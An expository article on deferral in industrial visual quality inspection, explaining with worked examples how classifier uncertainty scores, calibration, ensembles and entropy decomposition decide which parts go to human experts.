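# Handing uncertain predictions to human experts: deferral in industrial inspection and human-robot interaction

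## Inspection, deferral and the assumption that predictions are correct

Industrial inspection determines whether a manufactured part is good enough to leave the line. People have long done this work by eye and touch, and in many plants they still do. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026), a study of print defects on electric shaver chassis, describes the manual final check as a bottleneck at industrial scale because of its labour cost, the time it takes and differences between inspectors. Cameras and machine-learning models have taken over part of the job. The model is usually a classifier, a program that learns from labelled images to assign each new image to a class such as "good" or "defective".

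Every classifier makes some mistakes. Factories usually measure a model's accuracy before installing it and then act on each prediction as if it were correct. The alternative is deferral, in which the system acts on predictions with low uncertainty and passes the rest to a human expert to decide. This requires an uncertainty score for each prediction, which is higher when the prediction is more likely to be wrong, and a threshold, the score at which the system calls the expert. Similarly, a robot that works with people can respond to an ambiguous instruction by carrying out its best guess or by stopping to ask.

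### How an inspection station works

In *Production-Ready End-to-End Visual Quality Inspection for Defect Detection on Surfaces*, Trampert, Masiak and colleagues (2024) of ZF Friedrichshafen, a German automotive supplier, describe a working station that inspects a spring from the clutch pack of commercial vehicles. A conveyor belt delivers the spring, and a robot positions it under a camera dome. The cameras take several images of both sides under flashes from different angles, which gives an impression of depth and makes small scratches and pressure marks stand out. Software evaluates the images and reports either OK or NOK ("not OK") to the cell controller. The controller releases an OK spring for assembly. A NOK spring goes to an operator, who feels for grooves or looks closely, then scraps the spring or releases it.

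*Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) describes a station that inspects a cylindrical, reflective component. The component turns under two cameras in steps of 20 degrees, and the station takes two images at each of the 18 positions, or 36 per component. Turning the component and taking the images take up about 55% of the cycle. The full cycle is 27.3% shorter than that of the manual inspection it was compared with.

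Between the images and the result stands the classifier. For an image x, a neural-network classifier typically produces one probability for each class, and these probabilities add up to one. The station then takes the class with the highest probability as its decision:

decision(x) = the class k for which p(k | x) is largest

Suppose the model gives one spring a 0.97 probability of being good and another a probability of 0.52. Both springs pass, and the controller receives the same signal for each. From this point on, the design assumes that the prediction is correct, because no step after the classifier uses the probability. Engineers rarely write this assumption down because it is implicit in how the system is connected.

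Real stations often add further steps to this core. In the ZF system, three neural networks work in sequence on small patches of each image. A fast network flags suspicious patches generously, and slower, more precise networks re-examine the areas around them. Engineers can set how many NOK patches fail a spring. They might choose one for high sensitivity, or perhaps five within a given area for less. The station for the cylindrical component applies written rules on the size, location, category and number of detected marks before it rejects a part. Such steps improve the decision and let a plant set how severe a flaw must be, but they don't estimate how likely the model is to be wrong about a particular part.

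### What 97.9% accuracy means over a day

Consider a station that inspects 10,000 parts a day, of which 200 are defective. The model catches 95% of the defective parts and clears 98% of the good ones. One day's results look like this:

| | Station passes | Station rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good parts | 9,604 | 196 | 9,800 |
| Defective parts | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Total | 9,614 | 386 | 10,000 |

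The station classifies 9,794 parts correctly, or 97.9%. Its 206 errors are 10 escapes, which are defective parts that pass inspection, and 196 false rejects, which are good parts marked as defective. Just over half of the 386 rejected parts are good. Good parts outnumber defective ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly rejecting only 2% of them produces about as many rejections as catching most of the defective parts.

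A station with no camera that passed every part would be right on 98.0% of them, making it more accurate than the model, but it would let all 200 defects through. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to trust a model on a line where defects are rare, and the two error rates need separate attention.

The ZF team reported false rejects and escapes separately, at least at first. On a test set of 298 good and 88 defective springs approved by quality-assurance staff, the old image-processing system had an error rate of 27% and the new one 3.1%. Neither passed a defective spring. Both systems then ran side by side for months on 9,020 workpieces, with error rates of 16.83% and 2.80%, before ZF shut down the old one. These are ZF's own figures. The improvement in false rejects is large and held up over a long run. The evidence on escapes is thinner, because zero misses among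 88 defective springs is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. At the rates of the running example, a 3% miss rate would mean six escapes every day.

### The premises behind the assumption

Acting on every prediction is reasonable if the parts on the line resemble those in the training data, the lighting and production process do not change, the training labels were correct, and the average accuracy also holds for each individual part. All of these conditions can fail in a factory.

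Defects are the most important class to detect but the hardest to collect examples of, because a valuable production line makes very few of them, as *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* points out. This scarcity is a problem because learning-based methods perform well only near their training data. Products also vary. The ZF springs, for example, come in many variants that differ in diameter, material thickness and number of holes. *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles* (Thuy and Benoit, 2024) adds newly developed parts and unseen types of defect. These are out-of-distribution inputs, a kind absent from the training data. Neural networks tend to assign a high probability to a wrong label for such inputs, so inspectors can't simply rely on the probability to catch these errors.

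Changes in lighting and other capture conditions alter the image while the part stays the same. *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?* (Sikar, Garcez and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard term for this, covariate shift, which means that the inputs change but the right answer for a given input does not. Researchers usually measure the drop in detection performance in AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective image gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%.

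The measured effect of changes in capture conditions varies widely. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) reports results for two variants of one detector on MVTec AD 2, a public set of industrial images that shows each object under several lighting conditions. Underexposure lowered their AUROC by 2.6 and 4.0 points compared with regular lighting, while overexposure raised it by about one point. With only 15 defective and 4 to 12 good images per product and condition, differences of this size could be partly noise. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) reports far larger losses of 29.6 and 34.1 points for two other detectors, CSAD and SALAD, on a test set that mixed capture conditions.

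The two detectors failed in different ways. Most of CSAD's loss, 22.7 points, appeared even among images from a single condition, so the detector had become worse at telling good parts from defective ones. Most of SALAD's loss, 23.3 points, came from scores that shifted with the condition. A good part in a dark image could score higher than a defective part in a clean one, so no single cut-off could separate the two groups. Engineers could correct these shifts by recalibrating for each condition, provided they knew the condition had changed, but recalibration would not fix the loss CSAD showed within a single condition.

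Even a change of background can reduce a detector's performance. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the parts and defects of the older MVTec benchmark but replaced their backgrounds with random textures. The performance of popular detectors fell by 1.7 to 16 points. A fixed inspection station rarely has a background this extreme, so the experiment overstates the effect in most plants, but it shows that detectors respond to more than the part.

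The upstream process can also change. Trampert and colleagues give the example of replacing a conventional oven with an induction oven, which can alter the pattern of defects so much that an inspection system needs recalibration. On 16,153 more recently produced workpieces, the version of their own model that ZF first installed had an error rate of 4.42%, compared with 2.80% in its long-run acceptance test. A version that the team had kept updating with new data had an error rate of 2.58%. The team concluded that models can decline over time and that the original data had not covered every kind of error.

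The people who label patches disagree about borderline marks. In the ZF procedure, several experts judge each patch independently, and the team keeps only the patches on which all the experts agree, since even a few wrong labels can disrupt training. This filter removes borderline patches from the training data even though borderline springs still arrive on the conveyor, a drawback the team does not discuss.

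A label that was correct when an expert assigned it can also become wrong later. *Novel Anomaly Detection Scenarios and Evaluation Metrics to Address the Ambiguity* (2026) deals with changes in specification, where a manufacturer starts accepting a flaw it used to reject, or the reverse. Its experiments simulate the first case on the MVTec benchmark by redefining some small defects as normal, such as scratches and dust that cover on average less than 1% of the image. Sikar and colleagues use the term "concept drift" for a change in the relation between an input and its correct answer. When a specification changes in this way, the images look the same as before, so an inspection station's monitor would not detect the drift if it checked only the images.

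Even a correct average may not apply to every part. The 95% catch rate in the running example could consist of 160 deep scratches, all of which the model catches, and 40 faint ones, of which it catches 30. Its catch rate on faint scratches would then be only 75%. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), which classifies surface defects, contains a real example of such unevenness. Its classifier was right on 268 of 270 test images (99.3%), but on only 12 of the 14 images (86%) for which the highest probability was below 0.60. Both of its errors were in that group. Two errors are far too few to estimate a rate from, but they illustrate that deferral relies on errors being more common in some cases than in others and on the model's output helping to identify those cases.

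### Why the errors stay silent

In the ZF cell, an operator rechecks every spring that the software marks as NOK. If the spring is good, the operator releases it, and the plant's staff know that it was a false reject. A spring marked OK goes straight to assembly, and nobody looks at it again as part of the inspection.

Under the same arrangement in the running example, the operator re-examines 386 parts and, if always right, rescues the 196 good ones. The ten escapes are not among the re-examined parts, so the plant's records for the day show only the model's 196 corrected errors. Engineers could spend months greatly reducing that number without learning whether the number of escapes has risen or fallen. To learn that, they would have to sample the parts that passed. Ten escapes among 9,614 passed parts is about one in a thousand, so an audit of 100 passed parts a day would find one escape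 roughly every ten days.

Thuy and Benoit point out that an industrial classifier's performance can deteriorate over time without any warning to its users. The consequences depend on the part being inspected. *Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework* (2025), a guide to keeping people involved in machine-learning inspection, gives the example of train wheel bearings, where an undetected defect can derail a train and kill many people. The guide also notes that people cannot easily follow how machine-learning models reach a decision, which makes malfunctions hard to detect or rule out.

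A 2026 Tesla recall shows how long an inspection fault can go unnoticed. US rules require each new car to carry a certification label, which includes weight specifications, and Tesla used an automated vision-scanning tool to check for it. On April 17, 2026, a routine internal audit at the company's factory in Fremont, California, found a car without the label. Tesla then found that the scanning tool "was performing inconsistently", according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V315* (2026), the company's filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The recall covered 14,575 Model Y cars built between November 17, 2024 and April 21, 2026, and Tesla estimated that 45% of them, or about 6,560 cars, had the defect. The company knew of no related crashes, injuries or warranty claims. It repaired the tool and added manual checks at both factories involved.

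The filing does not mention machine learning or describe what the tool did when a reading was doubtful, so it is evidence about automated inspection in general, not about neural networks in particular. The filing reports that the affected cars left production over seventeen months, that no customer complaint revealed the problem, and that it was discovered only because somebody rechecked a car that had already passed.

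### A third outcome beside pass and reject

Deferral lets an inspection station send a part to an expert, instead of passing or failing it, when the prediction is too uncertain to act on. The ZF software does this by showing an operator any patch in which it has low confidence, for instance because the defect is new. The operator then decides, and the answer also becomes training data. *RobustDefect-LLM* lists human review as an outcome alongside accept, rework and reject.

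Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, a survey of the field, set out the formal version. Alongside the classifier f there is a selection function g, which equals 1 when the system decides a case by itself and 0 when it does not. With an uncertainty score u(x) and a threshold t, g(x) is 1 if u(x) is below t. (The survey uses a confidence score, which runs in the opposite direction.) Three quantities then describe how the system behaves:

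- Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides by itself, or E[g(X)], the average of g over all cases.
- Review rate is the share that goes to the expert, or one minus coverage.
- Selective risk is the error rate on the cases that the system decides by itself. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, it equals E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] divided by coverage, where Y is the true class.

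Suppose the station in the running example sends its 500 most uncertain parts to an expert each day. Assume, for illustration, that these include 7 of the 10 parts that would have escaped and 140 of the 196 that would have been false rejects. The review rate is 5% and coverage is 95%. Of the 9,500 parts the station still decides alone, it gets 59 wrong (3 escapes and 56 false rejects), so selective risk falls from 2.06% to 0.62%. If the station had picked the 500 parts at random, they would have included only about ten errors, and selective risk would have stayed at 2.06%. The gain comes entirely from the uncertainty score concentrating errors in the parts sent for review.

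At ZF, a person re-inspects every part that the machine rejects. This is also deferral, though a crude form of it, because the machine's verdict on those parts is not final. A rejection triggers the second inspection regardless of how uncertain the prediction is.

| Arrangement | Parts the expert sees | Coverage | Errors among parts the station decides alone | Selective risk | Escapes among those errors |
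|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station acts on every prediction | 0 | 100% | 206 | 2.06% | 10 |
| Expert re-inspects every rejection | 386 | 96.1% | 10 | 0.10% | 10 |
| Expert gets the 500 most uncertain parts | 500 | 95% | 59 | 0.62% | 3 |

Re-inspecting the rejections catches none of the escapes, yet it scores six times better on selective risk than deferring the uncertain parts. Selective risk counts a scrapped good spring and a defective spring in a gearbox as one error each, so an inspection line also needs a separate count of escapes. A plant could combine the two methods by sending the expert all rejections and the uncertain passes.

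A high review rate also makes a low selective risk easy to achieve. *RobustDefect-LLM* allows an automatic decision only if the highest probability is at least 0.90 and a further margin condition holds. Under this rule, 87.78% of the test images went to human review, including both of the classifier's errors. Coverage was about 12%, and selective risk on the remaining 33 images was zero. On a line inspecting 10,000 parts a day, the same review rate would send about 8,800 of them to people. The study treats its cut-offs as settings to adjust for each application and leaves their calibration to future work.

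Deferral guards only against classifier errors. As Sikar and colleagues stress, the classifier is one component in a larger system, and a fault in image capture or in the machinery that acts on the decision can undo a correct prediction.

The word "reject" has two meanings in this field. Machine-learning researchers often speak of "classification with rejection", where the model rejects a case by giving no answer. On a factory floor, a reject is a part that failed inspection. Here, "rejected" always has the factory meaning.

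Many studies use "abstention" and "deferral" interchangeably, but an abstaining system only withholds its output, while a deferring system hands the case to an expert. In the version of abstention with a fixed penalty a, which Ruggieri and Pugnana describe, the designer minimises E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X) + a · (1 − g(X))]. Deferral replaces the fixed penalty with the expert's own loss on that case, which can include both a penalty for consulting the expert and the chance that the expert is wrong. Two parts with equally uncertain predictions are therefore equivalent under abstention, but not under deferral if the expert can settle one by touch and can only guess at the other.

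When a model abstains on an inspection line, a person has to decide in its place, because every part must be either accepted or scrapped. In *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing* (2026), a model that abstained on a fairly small fraction of cases in synthetic benchmarks lowered its decision risk and was more reliable on the rest. The study presents this as a foundation for later work that would add human review, so its result covers only the cases that the model kept.

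At the other extreme, a person makes the final decision on every case and uses the model's predictions only as advice. The original R4VR framework required this. *Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework* relaxes the requirement as impractical where thousands of images need examination every day. When a person decides every case, coverage is zero, and selective risk is undefined because no decision is left to the model. If an inspector needs ten seconds for each part, checking all 10,000 parts in the running example takes almost 28 hours of work per day, or the full shifts of three or four people. Checking only the 500 deferred parts takes less than an hour and a half.

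## Turning a model's output into an uncertainty score

The uncertainty score determines which 500 parts reach the expert each day. The quickest scores to compute come from the probabilities the classifier already produces. Other methods run several networks, or one network several times, and measure how much the predictions differ. These methods take longer, but they can help distinguish parts that are hard to judge from parts the model has not learned enough about.

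### Scores from a single prediction

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, known as a logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns the K logits z₁, …, z_K into the class probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

If a spring has a logit of 3.5 for "good" and 0 for "defective", softmax gives it a 0.97 probability of being good. With a logit of 0.08 for "good", the probability is 0.52. Engineers commonly turn such probabilities into one of these uncertainty scores:

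- Highest probability: u = 1 − p₍₁₎, where p₍₁₎ is the largest of the probabilities.
- Margin: u = 1 − (p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎), where p₍₂₎ is the second largest.
- Entropy: u = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, measured in bits. It is zero when one class has all the probability and log₂ K when all the classes are equally likely.

The first spring scores 0.03, 0.06 and 0.19 bits on these measures. The second scores 0.48, 0.96 and almost exactly 1 bit.

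With only two classes, all three scores rank the parts in the same order, so a plant that defers a fixed number of parts defers the same ones whichever score it uses. With more classes, the rankings can differ. For example, one part might have probabilities of 0.50 for good, 0.50 for scratched and 0 for dented, and another might have 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The highest probability is the same for both. The first part is less certain by margin, but the second is less certain by entropy (1.5 bits against 1).

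Using entropy as the score can also send parts to the expert unnecessarily. A part with probabilities of 0.02 for good, 0.49 for scratched and 0.49 for dented has an entropy of 1.12 bits, even though it is almost certainly defective. If the station only has to accept or reject parts, engineers should add the defect probabilities together before computing the entropy, which lowers it to 0.14 bits.

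Ruggieri and Pugnana describe the highest probability as a widely used measure of confidence. They say any such measure should rank cases by their loss, so that the least confident predictions are the most likely to be wrong. This ranking does not require calibration, which would mean that the model is right 97% of the time when its stated probability is 0.97.

### Measuring and correcting calibration

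A classifier is calibrated if, among all the predictions to which it gives confidence p, a share p is correct. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the highest probability. No finite test set contains enough predictions at each exact value of p to check this, so researchers sort predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each:

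ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Suppose an engineer checks 1,000 predictions and finds the following:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 300 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.037, or 3.7%. The model is overconfident in every bin, and most overconfident on the doubtful predictions, which are the ones that matter for deferral. These make up only a tenth of the total, so they have little influence on the average. The ECE also depends on where the engineer draws the boundaries between bins, a weakness that Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) discuss in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

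Temperature scaling, the simplest common correction, divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above one pulls the probabilities closer together. At T = 2, the first spring's logit falls from 3.5 to 1.75 and its probability of being good falls from 0.97 to 0.85. Engineers choose T using labelled examples that the model did not train on. They pick the value that minimises the average of −log p, where p is the rescaled probability of the correct class. Dividing by T never changes which logit is largest, so the predicted classes and the accuracy stay the same.

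### Overconfidence in 2017 and since

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their time were badly calibrated, while smaller networks from earlier decades had been much better. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, an older five-layer LeNet had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53% and it tended to be overconfident. Temperature scaling cut the ResNet's ECE to 1.26%. A more flexible correction with thousands of parameters overfitted the small calibration set and raised the ECE to 25.49%.

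The team linked overconfidence to larger networks and weaker regularisation (techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely), but did not claim to have proved the cause. It argued that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the loss by pushing the probabilities closer to one, which makes the network more confident but no more accurate on new images.

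People still repeat as a general fact that neural networks are overconfident, but more recent work does not support so broad a claim. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported better calibration in newer designs such as the Vision Transformer. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) then found that several newer networks were underconfident. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of web photographs, ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of images correctly but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%, mostly due to underconfidence. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6%.

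Temperature scaling can also worsen calibration when the images change. At the two most severe levels of corruption on ImageNet, it raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of a network called EVA by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points. Corruption tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, so it can improve the calibration of an underconfident network. If temperature scaling has already corrected the underconfidence, the same corruption leaves the network overconfident.

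Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on four sets of medical images. These are probably a better guide to inspection than web photographs because they have few classes, standardised images and subtle differences between normal and abnormal, and the smallest set contains only 780 images. On these sets, the convolutional networks, which look for local patterns, were better calibrated than the transformers. When the team corrupted the skin images, calibration error rose together with classification error for every design, including those that had resisted this on ImageNet. Temperature scaling was among the most reliable corrections, but on three of the four datasets corrections helped less than they had on ImageNet.

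Whether a model's confidence is too high or too low also depends on the type of model and on how people obtain the confidence. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes the raw probabilities of CLIP and SigLIP, models that match images to text, as nearly uniform and therefore far too cautious. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that vision-language models were systematically overconfident when asked to state their confidence in words or numbers. Their ECE was above 25% in most settings for two of the three groups of models tested. A plant can't assume either error, so it has to measure calibration on its own parts, and again when the parts or the lighting change.

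### Good rankings with wrong probabilities

A well-calibrated score can be useless for deferral. The station in the running example is right on 97.94% of its parts. Suppose it reported a confidence of 0.9794 for every part. Its ECE would be zero because its confidence would match its accuracy. But all the parts would have the same score, so using the score to choose which ones to defer would be no better than choosing at random.

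Now suppose the station reports a confidence of 0.95 for the 500 parts it defers and 0.999 for the other 9,500. As before, the deferred parts contain 147 errors and the rest contain 59. The station is overconfident in both groups, because its accuracy is only 70.6% on the deferred parts and 99.4% on the others. Its ECE is 1.7%, worse than the constant score's, yet deferral removes 71% of its errors.

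*A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) tested seven models that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from images, using 13 datasets. Within an image, all seven gave lower confidence scores where their errors were larger. But they were overconfident wherever the audit could compare them with the truth, especially where their confidence was highest. A correction with two constants for each model and dataset removed most of the overconfidence without changing how the scores ranked the errors.

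Temperature scaling likewise preserves the order of parts when there are only two classes. With three or more, it can change the order slightly, because the highest probability depends on how many other classes score nearly as high. In either case, it is a poor way to fix a bad ranking. A plant needs only the ranking if it defers a fixed number of parts, but it also needs accurate probabilities if it compares the probability of a defect with the cost of a mistake.

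### Asking more than one network

A single softmax output does not show how it would have changed if training had gone slightly differently. Thuy and Benoit treat the uncertainty in that output as aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. They estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned, by comparing the predictions of several networks. If the networks agree on most parts but disagree on one, the training data did not determine how to classify that part.

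A deep ensemble applies this idea directly. Engineers train M networks on the same data, each from a different random starting point, run all of them on every image and average their probabilities:

p̄(k) = (1/M) · (p₁(k) + … + p_M(k))

Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard. The usual explanation for their success is that networks with different starting points reach different solutions, which agree near the training data and diverge away from it. An ensemble of M networks needs M times the training, computation and memory of one network. Ensembles of five are common, and adding more networks brings diminishing returns. The survey adds that calibrating the individual networks first removes part of the ensemble's advantage over other methods.

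Ensembles fail when their members are too alike. If all five networks have learned the same wrong rule, their disagreement will be near zero even though their answer is wrong. Versions that save computation by sharing weights between members run a greater risk of this. The survey cites 2026 work in which the members of one such version, the batch ensemble, behaved almost like a single network. However, Thuy and Benoit found the batch ensemble competitive with a full ensemble on images of industrial parts.

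Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run each image through the network S times. Different units are off in each pass, so the outputs vary, and their average and spread take the place of an ensemble's. Training takes no more computation than usual, but running an image through the network 30 times takes about 30 times as much as running it once.

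The passes all use variations of one trained network, so they cover a narrower range of solutions than separately trained networks do. They tend to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly for inputs far from the training data. The spread also depends on the dropout rate, so raising the rate to reduce overfitting also changes the uncertainty scores.

An evidential network produces its estimate in a single pass. Instead of one set of probabilities, it outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of probabilities is. In the standard version, the network gives each class an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0, and then

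αₖ = eₖ + 1, A = α₁ + … + α_K, pₖ = αₖ / A, u = K / A

The score u falls as the total evidence grows. With evidence of 8 for "good" and 0 for "defective", the probability of good is 9/10 and u is 2/10. With evidence of 89 and 9, the probability is the same (90/100), but u is only 2/100. A softmax output would be 0.90 in both cases, so it would not reflect the difference in total evidence.

The term "evidence" can be misleading because the network learns to output these numbers and can output large ones for an image unlike any it has seen. Gillis and Trappenberg list this overconfidence as a known weakness, along with sensitivity to a term in the training loss that controls how quickly evidence accumulates. Related designs address the overconfidence by training on unfamiliar inputs or by estimating how common an input is in the training data. Training on unfamiliar inputs works only if they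 resemble the ones that later appear on the production line.

The survey compares the methods as follows:

| Method | Training cost | Inference cost per image | Detecting out-of-distribution inputs | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 network | S passes | Medium | Medium |
| Deep ensemble | M networks | M passes | High | High |
| Evidential and related networks | 1 network | 1 pass | Medium to high | Medium |

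The ratings are judgements based on studies that used different datasets and networks. Deep ensembles are also the reference for "high", so they get top ratings partly by definition.

### Splitting total entropy in two

Several predictions for the same part make it possible to divide its uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic share. Imagine picking one of the M members at random and then drawing a class according to that member's probabilities. Over many repetitions, the classes follow the average p̄, so the uncertainty about the class is the entropy H(p̄). Somebody who knew which member had been picked would face only that member's entropy, H(pₘ), which averages (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) over all members. The difference between these two quantities is the mutual information I between the class and the member, or how much uncertainty disappears on learning which member is speaking for the ensemble.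 Rearranging gives

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

total = aleatoric + epistemic

*Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) interprets the epistemic term as the drop in entropy from knowing which model parameters are correct. Writing out the entropies shows how this relates to disagreement. Since p̄(k) is the average of the members' pₘ(k),

I = (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k) · log₂ (pₘ(k) / p̄(k))

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore the average divergence of the members' predictions from their mean. As *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) explains, the formulas apply to any finite set of predictions, so they work for dropout passes as well as for separate networks.

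Consider three parts, each with four members' probabilities that the part is defective:

| Defect probabilities | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Suppose the two members of an ensemble predict probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The average probability, 0.55, has an entropy of 0.99 bits. The individual predictions have entropies of 0.47 and 0.72 bits, which average 0.60 bits. The difference, 0.40 bits when calculated before rounding, is the epistemic uncertainty.

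A station that used only total entropy would treat these parts almost identically and defer all of them. Deferring them all is reasonable, but the expert's best response differs between parts. When all members output 0.5, the image is ambiguous according to every member, and labelling more images like it would not help. The expert needs new information about the part, such as a second look under different light, a reading from another sensor or the feel of the surface, because an expert who sees only the same image may do no better than the model.

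If two ensemble members are certain of a defect and two are certain there is none, at least two of them have learned something wrong. Engineers can add the expert's label to the training data to reduce the disagreement on similar parts. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that using total entropy to choose images for labelling wastes effort on ambiguous images. The part with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 would benefit from both a closer look and a label.

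The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what the model can observe. A groove that the overhead camera can't see causes aleatoric uncertainty for a model given only the overhead image. If the plant installs a side light, a model could learn to detect the same groove. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore describe the split as a modelling convention.

### Where the split misleads

Mutual information can be small even when the members would make opposite decisions. If their defect probabilities are 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, two would reject the part and two would pass it, but the epistemic share is only 0.03 bits out of a total of 1 bit. The formula attributes nearly all the uncertainty to ambiguity because each member's probability is close to 0.5.

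Researchers also disagree about how the measure should behave under complete ignorance. If the defect probabilities from a very large ensemble spread evenly from 0 to 1, its epistemic uncertainty is about 0.28 bits, far below the 1 bit for an ensemble split evenly between members certain of a defect and members certain there is none. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists this as one of several ways the measure lacks properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) questions whether the even spread should score higher, and traces another of the supposed violations to the choice of loss function. A more serious problem for inspection is that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty did little better than chance once the data contained real ambiguity, according to 2025 results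 cited in *An Isotropic Approach*.

Epistemic estimates may also shrink as networks grow, even if the training data remain limited, according to evidence reviewed in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026). A low value then reflects the model's size rather than what it has learned. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) proves that the aleatoric estimate can be trusted if the members' spread matches the real variation among inputs that receive the same prediction. This condition is stricter than ordinary calibration.

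*An Isotropic Approach* uses variance instead of entropy. For each class, the total uncertainty is p̄(1 − p̄), the aleatoric share is the average of pₘ(1 − pₘ), and the epistemic share is the variance of the members' probabilities. For the part at 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, this gives 0.2475 = 0.1250 + 0.1225, so the split is about half and half, compared with 60 to 40 using entropy. With either measure, the epistemic share is zero whenever all the predictions agree, even if they are wrong.

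### A test with very few defects

*Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, an August 2026 study of print defects on shaver chassis, shows how these measures behave when defects are scarce. The team had only 10 to 15 real training images per defect type, so it used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to bring each class up to 50, 100 or 500 images. It then trained two classifiers from the same base network. One was a deep ensemble of five members. The other approximated a Bayesian neural network, in which weights have probability distributions instead of fixed values, by randomly perturbing the weights in the later layers and running each image through several times.

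In the binary task, the classifiers had to tell fingerprints from smudges, and the test set consisted of 16 real images. Both classifiers got every image right at every training size. The Bayesian classifier had much better calibration scores:

| Binary task | 50 images per class | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, deep ensemble | 6.00% | 2.56% | 3.74% |
| ECE, Bayesian | 0.232% | 0.108% | 0.048% |
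| Epistemic uncertainty, deep ensemble | 0.0124 | 0.0320 | 0.0703 |
| Epistemic uncertainty, Bayesian | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true answers, improved by an even larger factor. These gains are weaker evidence than they look. When a model gets every test image right, its accuracy is 100% in each bin, so its ECE is one minus its average confidence. The ensemble's 6% means it was about 94% confident on average, and the Bayesian classifier's 0.232% means it was 99.8% confident. On such a test set, the most confident model always gets the best score, even if it would be just as confident when wrong.

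The three-class task added interrupted prints and had 24 test images, eight per class. It was hard enough to produce errors, and the Bayesian classifier no longer had a consistent advantage in ECE. With 500 training images per class, it classified 20 test images correctly and the ensemble 18, but its ECE was worse, at 24.5% against 19.7%. Its ECE was slightly better with 50 and 100 training images per class. The test set was so small that one or two different predictions could change the comparison.

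The Bayesian classifier was also slower, taking 0.51 seconds per image compared with 0.06 for the ensemble. Either would keep up with a line that takes one image of each part every few seconds. If a station takes 36 images of each component, classifying them one after another would take about 18 seconds with the Bayesian classifier and just over two with the ensemble.

The team attributes the Bayesian model's epistemic estimate of 0.00 to close agreement between the repeated passes on every image, which drove the variance-based estimate to zero, rather than to the model having nothing left to learn. It adds that the method is sensitive to the confidence of a single model on a small test set. The ensemble's members were trained separately and disagreed somewhat on the same 16 images. The small test set can't fully explain the zero, since the estimate comes from the passes over each image.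 A larger set would raise the estimate only if it included images on which those passes differ.

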